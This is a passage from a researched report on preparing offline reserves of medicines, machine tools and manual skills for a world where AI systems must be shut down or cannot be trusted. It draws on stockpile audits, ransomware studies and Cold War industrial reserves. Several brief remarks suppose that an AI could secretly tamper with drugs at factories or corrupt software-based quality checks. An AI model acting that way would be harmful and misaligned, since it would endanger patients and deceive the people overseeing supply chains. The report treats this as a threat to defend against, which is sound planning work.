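| Finished medicine | One to five years by the label, often longer | Storage at the right temperature |
| Active ingredient | Often several years, with retesting | Fillers or sterile water, packaging, a clean workroom, quality tests |
| Capacity to make medicines | As long as the staff and spare parts last | Starting chemicals, power, clean water, quality tests |

Manufacturing capacity doesn't expire on a set date, but production can stop if one chemical runs out. *America's Drug Supply Chain* (Doshi, 2026) reports that China is the only source of a key starting material for nearly 700 active ingredients used in the United States. A factory in a reserve would need its own store of such materials.

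### How long old drugs really last

Since 1986 the American military has tested many of its ageing medicines instead of throwing them away. Under the Shelf Life Extension Program, staff send sealed containers from each batch to laboratories of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which measure potency and other properties, such as whether tablets dissolve properly. A chemist fits a trend to the results of successive tests, and the batch gets a new expiry date if every property is projected to stay within its limits for more than a year.

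*Stability Profiles of Drug Products Extended beyond Labeled Expiration Dates* (Lyon, Taylor and colleagues, 2006) reports results for 3,005 batches of 122 products. The programme had extended the expiry dates of 88% of the batches, by 66 months on average. Many might have lasted longer, because the military stopped testing nearly half of the extended batches before they failed. *Some medications last long past expiration date* (Pharmacy Times) describes a separate study in which almost all the compounds tested were at full potency 28 to 40 years after their expiry dates.

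Even with these results, a town couldn't ignore the dates on its own medicines, because batches of the same product varied a great deal. Of 687 batches of atropine injectors, which treat nerve-agent poisoning, 28% failed their first test, while others lasted for years. The first 47 batches of diazepam injectors all passed their first test, and the 48th failed. A reserve would need a laboratory, or an agreement with one, to test its batches. The federal programme is open only to federal stockpiles, according to FDA's *Expiration Dating Extension*.

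The table compares five kinds of product. The extensions are averages from Lyon and colleagues, whose list included no insulin or vaccines.

| Product | Life beyond the label | Storage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 55 months for ciprofloxacin tablets | A cool, dry room | Some batches fail |
| Anaesthetics | 64 months for ketamine | A locked room | Some need machines or oxygen |
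| Intravenous fluids | 50 months for injectable saline | A large warehouse | Weight, and sterile water to make more |
| Insulin | Not tested | A refrigerator | Some patients die without it |
| Vaccines | Not tested | A refrigerator or freezer | Cold storage, and little use for a new disease |

Antibiotic tablets are the easiest of these to store. All 242 batches of ciprofloxacin passed every test, and only three of 169 batches of doxycycline tablets failed. But old antibiotics can be harmful as well as weaker. Two of 11 batches of tetracycline capsules eventually failed because they had built up a breakdown product that doctors associate with kidney damage.

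All six batches of the anaesthetic ketamine lasted at least three and a half years past their expiry date. Ketamine also suits a reserve because patients usually keep breathing on their own, so a surgeon can often operate without an anaesthetic machine. The local anaesthetic lidocaine also kept well, with 14 of 15 batches passing, but eight of nine batches failed when it was mixed with adrenaline, which reduces bleeding.

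Adrenaline (epinephrine) on its own also aged badly. Only about half the batches of epinephrine cartridges passed, and those gained less than two years on average. It is therefore a good candidate for local production. The United States recently started making it again after relying entirely on foreign factories for nearly four decades, according to *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026) by ASPR, the federal agency that prepares for health emergencies.

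### Cold storage and sterile water

Insulin takes up little space. A town of 100,000 might have 500 people with type 1 diabetes, who can't live without it. If each uses 40 units a day, a 90-day supply is 1,800 vials of 1,000 units each. These would fit in one large refrigerator, which might use 2 kWh a day, a tiny share of a hospital's emergency power supply.

The refrigerator could fail without anyone noticing. Manufacturers' usual advice to patients, to use insulin within about four weeks once it leaves the refrigerator, is cautious. A 2023 Cochrane review of the evidence by Bernd Richter and colleagues found that some unopened human insulin keeps for six months at up to 25°C and two months at up to 37°C. In a temperate country, a cool cellar could therefore protect part of a 90-day stock through a power cut.

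Vaccines vary more in how long they keep and how cold they must be. The FDA allowed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine to be stored for 12 months, frozen except for up to 30 days in a refrigerator. Some versions of Pfizer's needed a freezer at −60°C or colder. Janssen's kept for 11 months in an ordinary refrigerator. The FDA first allowed Janssen's vaccine three months and raised the limit four times as test results came in, so the short early limits partly reflected how new the vaccine was.

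Intravenous fluids need no refrigeration, but they are heavy. A hospital that uses 500 litres a day would have to store 45 tonnes to last 90 days. Few hospitals store that much. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded a North Carolina factory that made about 60% of the US supply, and hospitals postponed operations to save fluid.

The hard part of making saline, which is water with 9 grams of salt per litre, is purifying the water. Boiling it kills bacteria but leaves behind fragments called endotoxins, which can cause a dangerous fever if they enter the blood. Staff therefore have to distil the water or force it through very fine membranes, add pure salt, seal the solution in clean bottles and heat them under pressure, typically to 121°C for at least 15 minutes. Then they test samples for endotoxins, usually with an extract of horseshoe crab blood, which a reserve would also have to stock.

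Distillation takes a moderate amount of energy. Heating a litre of water from 20°C and boiling it away takes about 0.72 kWh, so 500 litres a day would take:

500 × 0.72 = 360 kWh

At 0.27 litres of diesel per kWh, that comes to about 8,700 litres over 90 days, which would add roughly 7% to the fuel for the hospital's most essential departments in the earlier example. A still that recovers its heat would need much less. The hospital would need only 405 kg of salt instead of 45 tonnes of bags. Staff could sterilise and refill glass bottles, which hospitals used before plastic bags.

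### How large a stock can a hospital rotate?

A hospital can avoid throwing medicines away by rotating its stock, as the waterworks would with its seals and grease. If the hospital holds *S* packs and uses *u* a month, each pack stays in storage for *S* / *u* months.

Suppose a hospital system uses 1,000 packs a month of a drug with a 36-month shelf life. If it holds 12,000 packs, each one waits 12 months and reaches a patient two years before it expires. If it holds 48,000, a new pack would have to wait 48 months, so it would expire a year before it was needed.

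In theory, a stock of up to 36,000 packs could rotate without waste. In practice, a pack might take six months to reach the hospital and a patient might take three months to finish it, which leaves 27 months and a maximum stock of 27,000. To keep 48,000 usable packs, a government would have to buy about 1,333 a month and discard about 333 a month, or 4,000 a year. If tests showed that every batch stayed usable for another 12 months, none would be wasted.

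Rotation fails for products that hospitals rarely use in normal times. If a nerve-agent antidote has a three-year shelf life, a region that uses one pack a month can rotate at most 36 packs. If it wants 10,000, it has to discard about 3,300 a year. The shelf-life programme therefore concentrates on antidotes and on drugs that the government buys in very large quantities.

Finnish law requires drug companies and hospitals to hold between three and ten months' normal consumption of many medicines. Ordinary patients use these medicines, so the holders can replace the stock before it expires. This rotation doesn't work for supplies that people need only in a disaster.

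Rotating stock is riskier when preparing for an AI takeover than for a hurricane, because an AI could secretly tamper with medicine at the factory. A hospital with a 12-month stock replaces all of it every year, so tampered medicine could fill the reserve before anyone knew there was a threat. A store of packs sealed before the AI existed would be useful for comparison, and some might still be good enough to use. Computers usually track the dates, but staff could rotate the stock without them by writing the date on each box and putting new deliveries at the back.

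### What stockpiles contained in 2020

In the United States, the Strategic National Stockpile shipped 90% of its COVID-19 supplies between 11 and 24 March 2020 and could not meet demand. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the health department's watchdog, found that distribution had worked well but the warehouses held the wrong supplies. Planners had bought mainly for anthrax, smallpox, chemical and nuclear attacks, and influenza, and had bought less of what hospitals could normally get from commercial suppliers. They had last completed the required annual review in 2016.

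Some of the equipment was also in poor condition. The New York Times reported in April 2020 that 2,109 ventilators were unavailable because a maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer. California's governor said that 170 ventilators sent to Los Angeles had arrived broken. A local fuel-cell company repaired them within days, which gives some hope that a town workshop could do the same.

Finland had a strong reputation for preparedness, but when it opened its emergency stores, officials found that some of the masks were out of date, according to RUSI's *Lessons from Coronavirus*. The state's technical research centre had tested expired protective equipment that February, and *The Finnish State will ensure the sufficiency of protective equipment* (2020), from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, included it in the country's usable supplies. Hospital staff were less satisfied,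 and a union official said some of the equipment smelled bad, The Nomad Today reported. Both accounts may be right, since a mask can smell of old rubber and still filter air, but people are unlikely to trust a reserve that nobody has explained to them.

Reserves nearer to patients had similar faults. American veterans' hospitals each kept an emergency cache of about a month's medicines and supplies, but auditors found missing or expired items, according to FEDweek's *Pandemic Revealed that Some VA Emergency Supplies Were Expired, Audit Says*. A 2018 review had already found that some caches were not ready.

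After its shortages, the American stockpile added sedatives for patients on ventilators, which it had not held before the COVID-19 pandemic, GAO reported. But a shutdown meant to stop an AI would cause different shortages, probably starting with insulin and intravenous fluids, and planners who prepare only for another COVID-19 could again lack the medicines they need.

### The American and European reserves in 2026

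The United States created its API reserve in 2020, but by August 2025 it was nearly empty, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Trump executive order directs ASPR to secure stockpiles of critical drug APIs* (2025). An executive order that month directed ASPR to choose about 26 critical drugs and obtain a six-month supply of their ingredients. ASPR placed the first ingredients in the reserve at the end of 2025. It has since obtained initial supplies for medicines including antibiotics, painkillers, hormones and asthma drugs, and is considering ingredients for drugs that prevent blood clots.

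In September 2026 the government announced that drug companies would contribute another 290 tonnes, as IANS's *US builds emergency medicine stockpile* (2026) reported. If all of this were an antibiotic in 500 mg capsules, it would make 580 million capsules, or about 28 million week-long courses at three capsules a day. That would be a useful amount, but it would treat only about one American in twelve once.

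Six months is twice as long as the Australian Signals Directorate wants utilities to run in isolation. The ingredients would be useful during a shutdown only if somebody could turn them into medicines without the usual factories. A local reserve might fill capsules by hand. With a simple board that holds 100 capsules, a few workers could fill several thousand a day, enough for a town but far too few for a country. Injectable drugs need much better equipment.

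The European Commission published a stockpiling strategy in July 2025 that covers medicines along with food, water and fuel. It relies heavily on coordination, including a network for governments to share information about their stocks and plan joint stockpiles. This should help when one country runs short and another has plenty, but it should help much less if networks are shut down across the continent.

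### Can a machine make medicines on site?

DARPA has paid for several attempts to make drugs where soldiers need them. In 2016 an MIT-led team described a machine about the size of a refrigerator that made four common drugs from simpler chemicals: an antihistamine (diphenhydramine), a local anaesthetic (lidocaine), a sedative (diazepam) and an antidepressant (fluoxetine). Operators reconfigured it for each drug. It produced hundreds to thousands of liquid doses a day that met official American pharmacopoeia standards for purity and strength.

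The machine pumped chemicals continuously through heated tubes instead of mixing them in large tanks, then purified and dissolved the product. Computers controlled the equipment, and sensors monitored the reaction. The machine could presumably work without an outside network, but it would still need trustworthy software, purified chemicals and somebody who understood the process.

Storing a drug as powder would often be cheaper than making it with the machine. A thousand 5 mg doses of diazepam contain 5 grams of the drug, so one kilogram in a cupboard equals 200 days of production at a thousand doses a day. The machine makes more sense for a drug that degrades quickly in storage or one that nobody expected to need.

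Proteins such as insulin are harder to make. In 2018 a team at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, described a portable device that used freeze-dried extracts of hamster cells to make small amounts of several proteins within hours. The same year, researchers at MIT reported a benchtop system that grew yeast and could make hundreds to thousands of doses of human growth hormone or two other proteins in about three days. DARPA supported both projects. Neither team reported making insulin, but factories already make it in yeast, so the MIT system looks like a plausible starting point for making it in isolation.

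More recent work relies even more on computers. ASPR is funding four organisations to show how AI, automation and constant quality monitoring could make drug production faster and more flexible. Some of the projects can 3D-print medicines at or near hospitals. This could be very helpful after a storm, but in a reserve against AI, staff could not rely on software alone to determine whether a batch is safe.

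A local producer should therefore have a way to check its medicines that doesn't use the machine's sensors. Health workers in many poorer countries already use the Minilab, a portable kit from a German charity. They dissolve a tablet, put a drop on a coated plate and let a solvent carry it upwards. They then compare the position and size of the spot the drug leaves with those of a known sample. The test catches a wrong or very weak drug but may miss a small error in the dose, and it can't show that an injection is sterile.

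ASPR (2026) notes that backup production at ordinary factories needs trained staff, reliable inputs and quality systems, and that a second production line on the same site may flood along with the first. Similarly, a town with one drug-making machine could lose production if its only operator fell ill.

### What care on paper costs

Even with enough medicine, a hospital needs its records to give the right drug to the right patient, and a generator won't restore access to them if the computers can't be trusted. Ransomware attacks provide the best evidence of what happens in that situation.

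McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked 74 attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to the records of Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. They compared patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with patients at hospitals that had not been attacked. They adjusted for the fact that people still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have just left.

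In the final version, which Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) published in an economics journal, deaths in hospital among these patients rose by 34% to 38%. Hospitals also treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In the earlier version, a 36% rise in deaths meant about 12 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Estimates of the rise reached 55% for the most disruptive attacks.

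The earlier version found no rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the patients might have died within weeks anyway, or the effect may have been too small to detect among the other deaths. Staffing at the attacked hospitals did not fall noticeably compared with other hospitals, so a staff shortage is unlikely to explain the deaths.

The WannaCry ransomware attack on Britain's National Health Service in 2017 did less damage. Daily admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%, according to *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019).

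During these ransomware attacks, neighbouring hospitals still had their computers and took most of the patients whom the attacked hospitals could not treat, which put them under strain too. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) found more ambulances and longer waits at two emergency departments near a hospital group under attack. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that at neighbouring hospitals during one attack, the share of people who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. Those percentages come from only a few dozen patients. In a general shutdown, no hospital could send patients to a neighbour with working computers, so the ransomware figures may understate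 the harm.

Most of these hospitals had no warning, though, and a hospital that had practised working on paper would probably do better. It should prepare for the failures that Straw and colleagues collected from 59 studies and from posts on Reddit. Staff lost access to the emergency treatment instructions on their internal website. They missed allergies that nobody had written down at admission, and some had to work out chemotherapy doses from memory. Laboratory workers put the wrong names on samples.

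Many of the failures involved equipment and communications rather than records. Networked refrigerators stopped working, which limited the supply of blood products. Electronic doors and pagers failed, and staff described being unable to reach the right colleague while patients were dying. A French hospital cancelled operations because it could no longer show which instruments were sterile. On some wards, nurses gave patients bells and whistles to call for help.

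Most of the remedies are cheap: printed treatment instructions and dose tables, allergy wristbands, paper drug charts, refrigerators with their own thermostats, and doors that open with a key. Replacing a scanner or a radiotherapy machine would be far more expensive, and some cancer patients would get worse treatment however well the hospital had prepared. A hospital could find gaps in its preparations by running one ward on paper for a weekend, with the computers still on in case a patient needed them.

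## What happened to industrial reserves kept for earlier emergencies?

For more than 40 years after the Second World War, the United States stored lathes, grinding machines and whole factories in case a war started without warning. This stockpile is the closest precedent for a non-networked reserve of workshops. Government auditors examined it repeatedly, so there is good evidence of how the machinery aged.

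### Why the United States stored machine tools

Two world wars showed that money alone could not equip factories quickly. The US government ordered 23,405 tanks for the First World War, but none arrived in time even for training, as Vawter recounts in *Industrial Mobilization* (1983). During the Second World War, it built 1,600 new plants. After the war, it sold off machine tools at 15 cents on the dollar, and 34 toolmakers lost so much business that they closed.

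In 1948 Congress passed the National Industrial Reserve Act, which let the Secretary of Defense keep surplus plants and tools for immediate use in an emergency. When the Korean War began two years later, tools were again in short supply. An Army commander warned that the shortage would delay the start of production on a new tank by six or seven months, according to Hennig and Cusmina's *Plant Equipment Packages* (1990), a thesis by two US Navy officers. Many of the plants the government had kept were also in poor repair. Vawter cites an estimate that spending $10 million a year on maintenance in the five years before the war would have saved $200 million to $300 million.

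By the end of 1972, the stored machines were in three groups. GAO, Congress's auditor, described the groups in a letter to the House appropriations committee.

| | Pieces | Original cost | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant equipment packages | 36,000 | $625 million | Production lines for particular weapons or ammunition |
| General reserve | 23,000 | $333 million | Newer tools that defence factories were likely to reuse |
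| National reserve | 11,400 | $84 million | Mostly older tools, many of them on loan to schools |

The armed services managed the packages, and the Defense Industrial Plant Equipment Center in Memphis managed the general reserve. The General Services Administration, which looks after government property, stored most of the national reserve and ran the school loans. The government also owned 131 entire plants by March 1977, according to Rothwell's *Maintaining Excess Capacity in DOD Industrial Reserve Facilities Costs the Government Billions* (1978).

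The reserves were useful during the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1968, the Defense Department withdrew equipment worth $627 million from the general reserve and $28 million from the national one. It presumably took the best machines first, which would help explain what auditors found later.

### The 1984 audit

At the end of 1983 the general reserve held 14,500 pieces of equipment, which had cost almost $385 million. Their average age was well over 25 years, and most had not run for at least seven years, as GAO reported in *DLA's Restructuring of the Industrial Plant Equipment General Reserve* (1984). The law required equipment that the armed forces could use immediately, but at the largest depot, in Mechanicsburg, Pennsylvania, about 74% of the machines needed repair before they could work at full capacity.

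GAO added that 27% "of this equipment" could run without repair, though not to its design specifications. About 1,100 machines could have done rough work if the 27% refers to all 4,100 pieces in the depot, or about 820 if it refers only to those that needed repair.

Repairs were slow. GAO randomly sampled 100 pieces that the depot had shipped in 1983. Of the 53 that came from the general reserve, 24 had taken 9.5 to 21.5 months to repair and rebuild. A presidential commission on government costs had put the usual delay at about 14 months and found that many customers had begun to take machines unrepaired and fix them themselves.

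The Defense Logistics Agency, which controlled the Memphis centre, had estimated in 1981 that repairing and delivering the reserve's equipment in a mobilisation would take at least three to five years. A rough calculation makes this look plausible. About 3,000 machines at Mechanicsburg needed repair, and the depot shipped 535 pieces in 1983. At that rate, clearing the backlog would have taken nearly six years, or about three at twice the rate.

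The audit also offers a check on the fault rate assumed earlier for idle plant, 0.2 hidden faults a year. If every machine had arrived in working order and then stood for seven years, having 74% in need of repair would imply this many faults a year:

−ln(0.26) / 7 ≈ 0.19

That is close to the invented figure, but the true rate was probably lower, because many machines probably arrived worn out and some had been in storage much longer than seven years.

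### Why the reserve decayed

The reserve's managers never learned which machines a war would require. GAO found in *Management of Department of Defense Industrial Plant Equipment Can Be Improved* (1976) that the armed services could say what weapons they would want, but had no practical way to work out which machines would be needed to make them. Eight years later, the services still had not stated their wartime needs for machine tools.

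The Memphis centre therefore made its own estimates. For each of about 4,000 categories, it set the wartime requirement as the number of machines in use in 1968, the peak year of the Vietnam War, minus the number in use at the time of the estimate. If factories had used 1,000 lathes of one type in 1968 and only 200 in 1983, the centre's target was 800, even if a better lathe had replaced the other 800.

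The centre also had little reason to throw anything away. Consultants at the Logistics Management Institute called its decisions arbitrary and biased towards keeping equipment. Because the centre paid for storage and repairs, its customers could not fairly compare the cost of an old machine with that of a new one. Today a service that takes equipment from the reserve must by law pay the full cost of storing and repairing it.

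Much of the delay in repairs came from waiting for parts. Some of the companies that had made them no longer existed. Others did not want to make a handful at a time and waited until enough orders had built up. The centre had to compete with other customers for precision parts, which manufacturers made in very small batches, and government purchasing procedures added to the delay.

Meanwhile, new machine tools became faster and more accurate. Most of the reserve dated from the Second World War and the Korean War, and a group of military commanders reported in 1982 that much of it was obsolete or could no longer cut accurately enough. Obsolescence is a different problem from wear, because an old lathe in good condition can still make a pump shaft designed in 1950, while a lathe with worn bearings needs repair whatever it makes.

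### The 1984 remedy

In August 1984 the Defense Department approved a plan to dispose of most machines that had not been in recent demand. The centre would calculate the average annual demand for each type of machine over the past three to five years. It would accept more machines if it had less than five years' supply at that rate, and start disposing of them if it had more than seven. The plan also allowed a stock level based on 15% of the machines in use. It made exceptions for large, expensive equipment that took a long time to obtain and that private industry did not normally have.

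GAO would have preferred to base the reserve on wartime needs, but nobody had stated those needs, so it accepted recent demand as a reasonable substitute. A good practical argument for the plan was that a small reserve of working machines is better than a large one full of broken machines. Recent demand may also be a fair guide if a war would require more of what factories already make.

Keeping up to seven years' worth of requested machines is a poor guide for a world without networks. Suppose factories request 20 computer-controlled milling machines a year, but only one hand-operated lathe every five years. The rule would keep up to 140 milling machines and only one lathe. The 15% measure would not help much if factories had already replaced most of their hand-operated lathes. Using the discredited comparison with 1968 would, by accident, have kept more of the machines that a reserve against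 AI might need.

A planner could keep the rule for ordinary equipment and widen the exception to cover anything essential that can run without outside software. Someone would still have to decide how many of each machine to keep, or warehouses could fill up as they did under the old system.

### Two lathes in California

In September 1990, engineers at the Riverbank Army Ammunition Plant in California tried to run two large lathes that had stood idle since the 1970s. The lathes had once been part of a mortar shell production line, and official records listed both as usable without repair.

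One lathe did not start, and the engineers found that all its bearings needed replacing. The other started after about 32 hours of cleaning and preparation, but its work was not accurate enough. For example, the wall of each shell had to be at least 160 thousandths of an inch thick. The lathe had eight spindles, and shells from the worst one averaged 160.9, with a typical standard deviation across the spindles of 1. Engineers judge a machine by how far its average is from the nearest limit, measured in units of three standard deviations:

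(160.9 − 160) / (3 × 1) = 0.30

They want at least 1.33 and reject anything below 1. If the thicknesses were normally distributed, about 18% of the shells from that spindle would have been too thin.

The lathes oiled themselves only while running. In storage, their heavy spindles had scratched and flattened the poorly lubricated bearings they rested on for years. Two lathes are a tiny sample, and results elsewhere varied. When the Army restarted part of a rifle production line at Rock Island Arsenal in 1986, only four of 29 idle machines had major bearing problems. But in a much larger 1978 study, only 463 of 2,447 stored items needed no repair.

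Inspectors had missed the faults at Riverbank because they only looked at the machines. According to Hennig and Cusmina, an inspection trip cost about $2,760, while preparing the plant's 14 idle lathes of this make for a test under power would have cost $22,400. Skipping the test saved money at first, but repairing the two faulty lathes later cost $44,000, or $22,000 each. The plant's engineer recommended running each lathe for 20 minutes a month, which would cost about $600 a year per lathe, including preparation. Over 14 years, that would have cost $8,400 a lathe.

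Running all 14,500 pieces in the 1983 general reserve once a month would have cost $8.7 million a year at the same rate, compared with the Memphis centre's total budget of $21.5 million. The $8.7 million excludes the cost of first repairing the machines and connecting them to power, and some would have needed more attention than a lathe.

Parts were also a problem here, because the lathes' manufacturer had no matched sets of front bearings in stock. It could not have supplied everything for even one more such repair, and new bearings could take six months to arrive.

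### How the Navy kept older machines working

When the Defense Department's inspector general examined the stored production lines in 1983, the Navy's were ready for use and the Army's idle equipment was not, although the Navy's machines were older. About 76% of the equipment in the Navy's lines was more than 30 years old, compared with 53% in the Army's.

The Navy kept its machines connected to power at the factories that would use them in a war, and ran them at least part of the time. At one plant in Bristol, Tennessee, workers could sometimes complete a month's orders in a week. The Navy's experience is good evidence that use matters more than age, but its task was easier than the Army's. In 1990 the Navy had eight packages to look after, while the Army had 92, and the Navy had peacetime orders to keep its machines busy.

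Whole plants could earn money for their own upkeep. By the late 1970s, contractors were renting spare capacity in 42 Navy and Air Force plants for commercial work. At three Air Force plants that Rothwell described, more than 80% of the rent went towards major repairs. Rothwell objected that Congress had not reviewed this spending and that some rents looked too low. A waterworks could maintain a reserve workshop the same way, provided the tenant did not replace the old machines with networked ones.

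### How the American reserve shrank

In November 1986 the Defense Department ordered the services to get rid of all but the most essential idle property. The Air Force had already closed all its plant equipment packages, and by October 1990 only 100 remained across the services. Hennig and Cusmina recommended closing any remaining packages that were not connected to power.

The government also sold plants to the companies that ran them. In 1989 it sold one to General Electric for $18.1 million, along with 513 pieces of equipment. The Memphis centre had uses elsewhere for 174 of them, which would have cost $26 million to replace, according to GAO's *Property Management* (1992). General Electric auctioned some of the equipment within months. The Defense Department objected that the machines were never available to the centre because they had not been idle.

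By then the centre was most useful as a source of rebuilt second-hand machines. Over three years it spent $32 million overhauling more than 1,000 pieces and reissued them, which saved the services from buying about $125 million of new equipment. These savings are weak evidence of whether the rest of the reserve was ready for a war.

The department later consolidated its repair work, planning to move the work done at an Army depot in New York State to Mechanicsburg, as GAO reported in *Depot Maintenance* (1992). In 1994 Congress allowed schools to keep tools they had on loan unless the military still needed them. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code still provides for the reserve but limits it to the minimum needed for immediate use in an emergency, and requires the Secretary of Defense to dispose of any excess quickly.

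### Finland's supply system and Sweden's steam engines

Finland relies much more on companies that are already operating. Its National Emergency Supply Agency, founded in 1993, works with groups of companies, in fields such as food, energy and telecommunications, that plan together how to keep working in a crisis. State stockpiles, including several months' supply of grain and fuel, are funded by a small charge on fuel and electricity, so the agency has a steadier income than an American depot that had to request money each year.

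The United States also planned with private companies, but GAO's *DOD's Industrial Preparedness Program Needs National Policy To Effectively Meet Emergency Needs* (1981) reported that the companies were not paid for this work and supplied incomplete and unreliable information. Finnish companies also take part largely by choice, so steady funding and regular contact may matter more than legal compulsion. Even so, in spring 2020 the Finnish agency spent millions of euros on masks that proved unsuitable for hospitals, and its director resigned.

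The companies that give Finland its strength depend on computers and networks like companies anywhere else, which is a weakness in a reserve against AI. The agency could use its approach to fund workshops that run without computers or networks, but the approach does not produce such workshops by itself.

Sweden and the Soviet Union kept steam locomotives in storage for decades after electric and diesel engines had replaced them in ordinary service. These were closer to a non-networked reserve. A steam locomotive can burn coal or wood and needs no overhead wires or software, though it does need a lot of water, a sound boiler and a crew that knows how to fire it. Heritage railways later ran some of the Swedish engines, which suggests that careful storage can work. But neither country fought the war it was preparing for, so nobody found out how many of the locomotives would have started when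 needed.

### What a reserve against AI could copy

A reserve against AI takeover has less time for repairs than a wartime reserve. The delays at Mechanicsburg happened while telephones, railways and toolmakers were still working. A district should therefore store spare parts, drawings and repair tools beside each machine, and buy the parts while somebody still makes them.

It should also work out how many machines it needs, which the American services never managed to do for machine tools. Suppose a district expects to make 400 shafts, gears and valve stems a month, and each takes 1.5 hours on a hand-operated lathe, for a total of 600 hours. One lathe running 40 hours a week provides about 170 hours a month, so the district needs four, and perhaps a fifth in case one breaks. The figure of 400 is invented, but a waterworks and a hospital could estimate their own shares from repair records.

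Most old machines run no software, an advantage the auditors had no reason to value. In 1979 the Defense Department owned $336 million worth of tools controlled by computers or punched tape, according to GAO. That was about 6% of the $5.4 billion the department's plant equipment had cost by 1976.

The presidential commission had complained that the general reserve suited job shops, which make parts in small numbers, better than mass production. That was a serious fault in a reserve meant to produce weapons by the thousand, but such a reserve would suit a district repairing its own pumps. The machines' age is no benefit in itself, though, because manufacturers still sell new hand-operated lathes. A district that bought one would avoid software without searching for parts from a company that closed in 1950.

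The school loans may be the best part of the American system to copy. At the end of 1972, 394 schools in 44 states had 7,921 tools on loan from the national reserve. The schools paid for maintenance, and students presumably learned to use the machines. The Defense Department never asked for any of them back during the Vietnam War, so nobody tested whether it could have collected them quickly. A district reserve would not need to collect its tools, because the school could make the parts in its own workshop. The district would need the school to agree to keep the old lathes when it bought computer-controlled ones.

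Public purchasing could keep other workshops busy. For suitable peacetime purchases, the online code of federal regulations (eCFR) already directs American agencies to invite companies that have agreed to produce essential goods in an emergency. *Arsenal in Transition*, published by the Washington think tank CSBA, presents a Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network as a modern way to convert civilian industry in an emergency. For a reserve against AI, a town could order some of its ordinary pump shafts from a workshop that makes them by hand. If each cost $100 more than a factory-made shaft and the town bought 50 a year, it would pay an extra $5,000 a year to keep the lathe in use.

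## Do people keep the skills to run plant by hand?

A town that orders hand-made pump shafts keeps a working lathe and a machinist who is in practice. The operators of an automatic waterworks don't get that practice, because in a year without breakdowns they may never start a pump themselves. They could be running the plant by hand for the first time when an intruder takes over its controllers.

### Why automation takes away practice

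Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives the classic explanation of this problem. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automatic controls fail. By then something is usually wrong with the plant, so running it by hand takes more skill than on an ordinary day.

Suppose a worker has to dose chlorine by hand, and the water takes 30 minutes to travel from the dosing point to the gauge. A novice who reads a low level raises the dose, sees no change after ten minutes and raises it again. Half an hour later the level is far too high, and the novice cuts the dose too much. An experienced operator makes one change of about the right size and waits. Bainbridge warns that people who stop practising lose this sense of how much to adjust and how long to wait. Somebody who ran the plant well ten years ago may be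 a novice again. They can't easily tell whether a swing in the reading comes from a fault in the plant or a bad adjustment.

Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they often use. Classroom teaching without practice helps little. An operator also needs to know how the plant has been running that day. In manually run plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. A worker who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no such preparation.

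Watching the automatic system doesn't make up for the lost practice. Even a motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a screen where little happens, and people who have to keep a log can write down the numbers without noticing them.

Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their staff had learned by running them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Most of those staff have now retired. Bainbridge argued from earlier experiments and didn't measure how much skill the operators at any plant had lost. The paper mentions one plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was there, which kept them in practice.

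### What a manual can't hold

A utility can write down the order in which to open the valves, the normal chlorine dose and the crew's telephone numbers, but describing how a pump sounds just before it fails is much harder. Sociologists call know-how that is hard to put into words "tacit knowledge", and people mostly learn it by working beside someone who has it.

In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if people stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, they could partly "uninvent" them, and would have to rediscover some of the skill to build them again. The American weapons designers they interviewed had equations, computer models and test records, but still relied on tacit judgement that newcomers took years to learn.

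"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995) argues that building nuclear weapons depends partly on know-how that isn't written down and can be lost. It finds some support in how long other countries took to copy the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union took four, although its spies had supplied a detailed description of the American design. Britain took nearly six from its decision in January 1947, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But the Soviet Union and Britain were also short of money and of uranium or plutonium, so missing know-how can explain only part of the delay.

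A clearer case is Fogbank, a secret material in some American warheads. A factory in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government wanted more around 2000, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experienced staff had left, as GAO reported in 2009. The government spent $23 million looking for a substitute and another $69 million fixing production problems before the factory succeeded in making Fogbank again in 2008.

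Los Alamos later explained that one cause was a modern cleaning step, which removed an essential impurity that the original ingredients had contained. The workers of the 1980s hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so better records or interviews with them might not have revealed it, and the engineers had to find it by experiment.

Waterworks skills are easier to relearn than those of a bomb factory, because an operator can see within minutes whether a pump is running properly. A crew could relearn much of the work by trial and error, provided their mistakes didn't make the water unsafe. A town most needs an experienced teacher for tasks where mistakes are dangerous or slow to show, such as dosing chemicals or keeping a clogged filter working through a week of muddy river water.

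An organisation that has lost a skill may need only an outside teacher to recover it. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because of concern about cyberattacks. The Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject and could help.

### How fast do unused skills fade?

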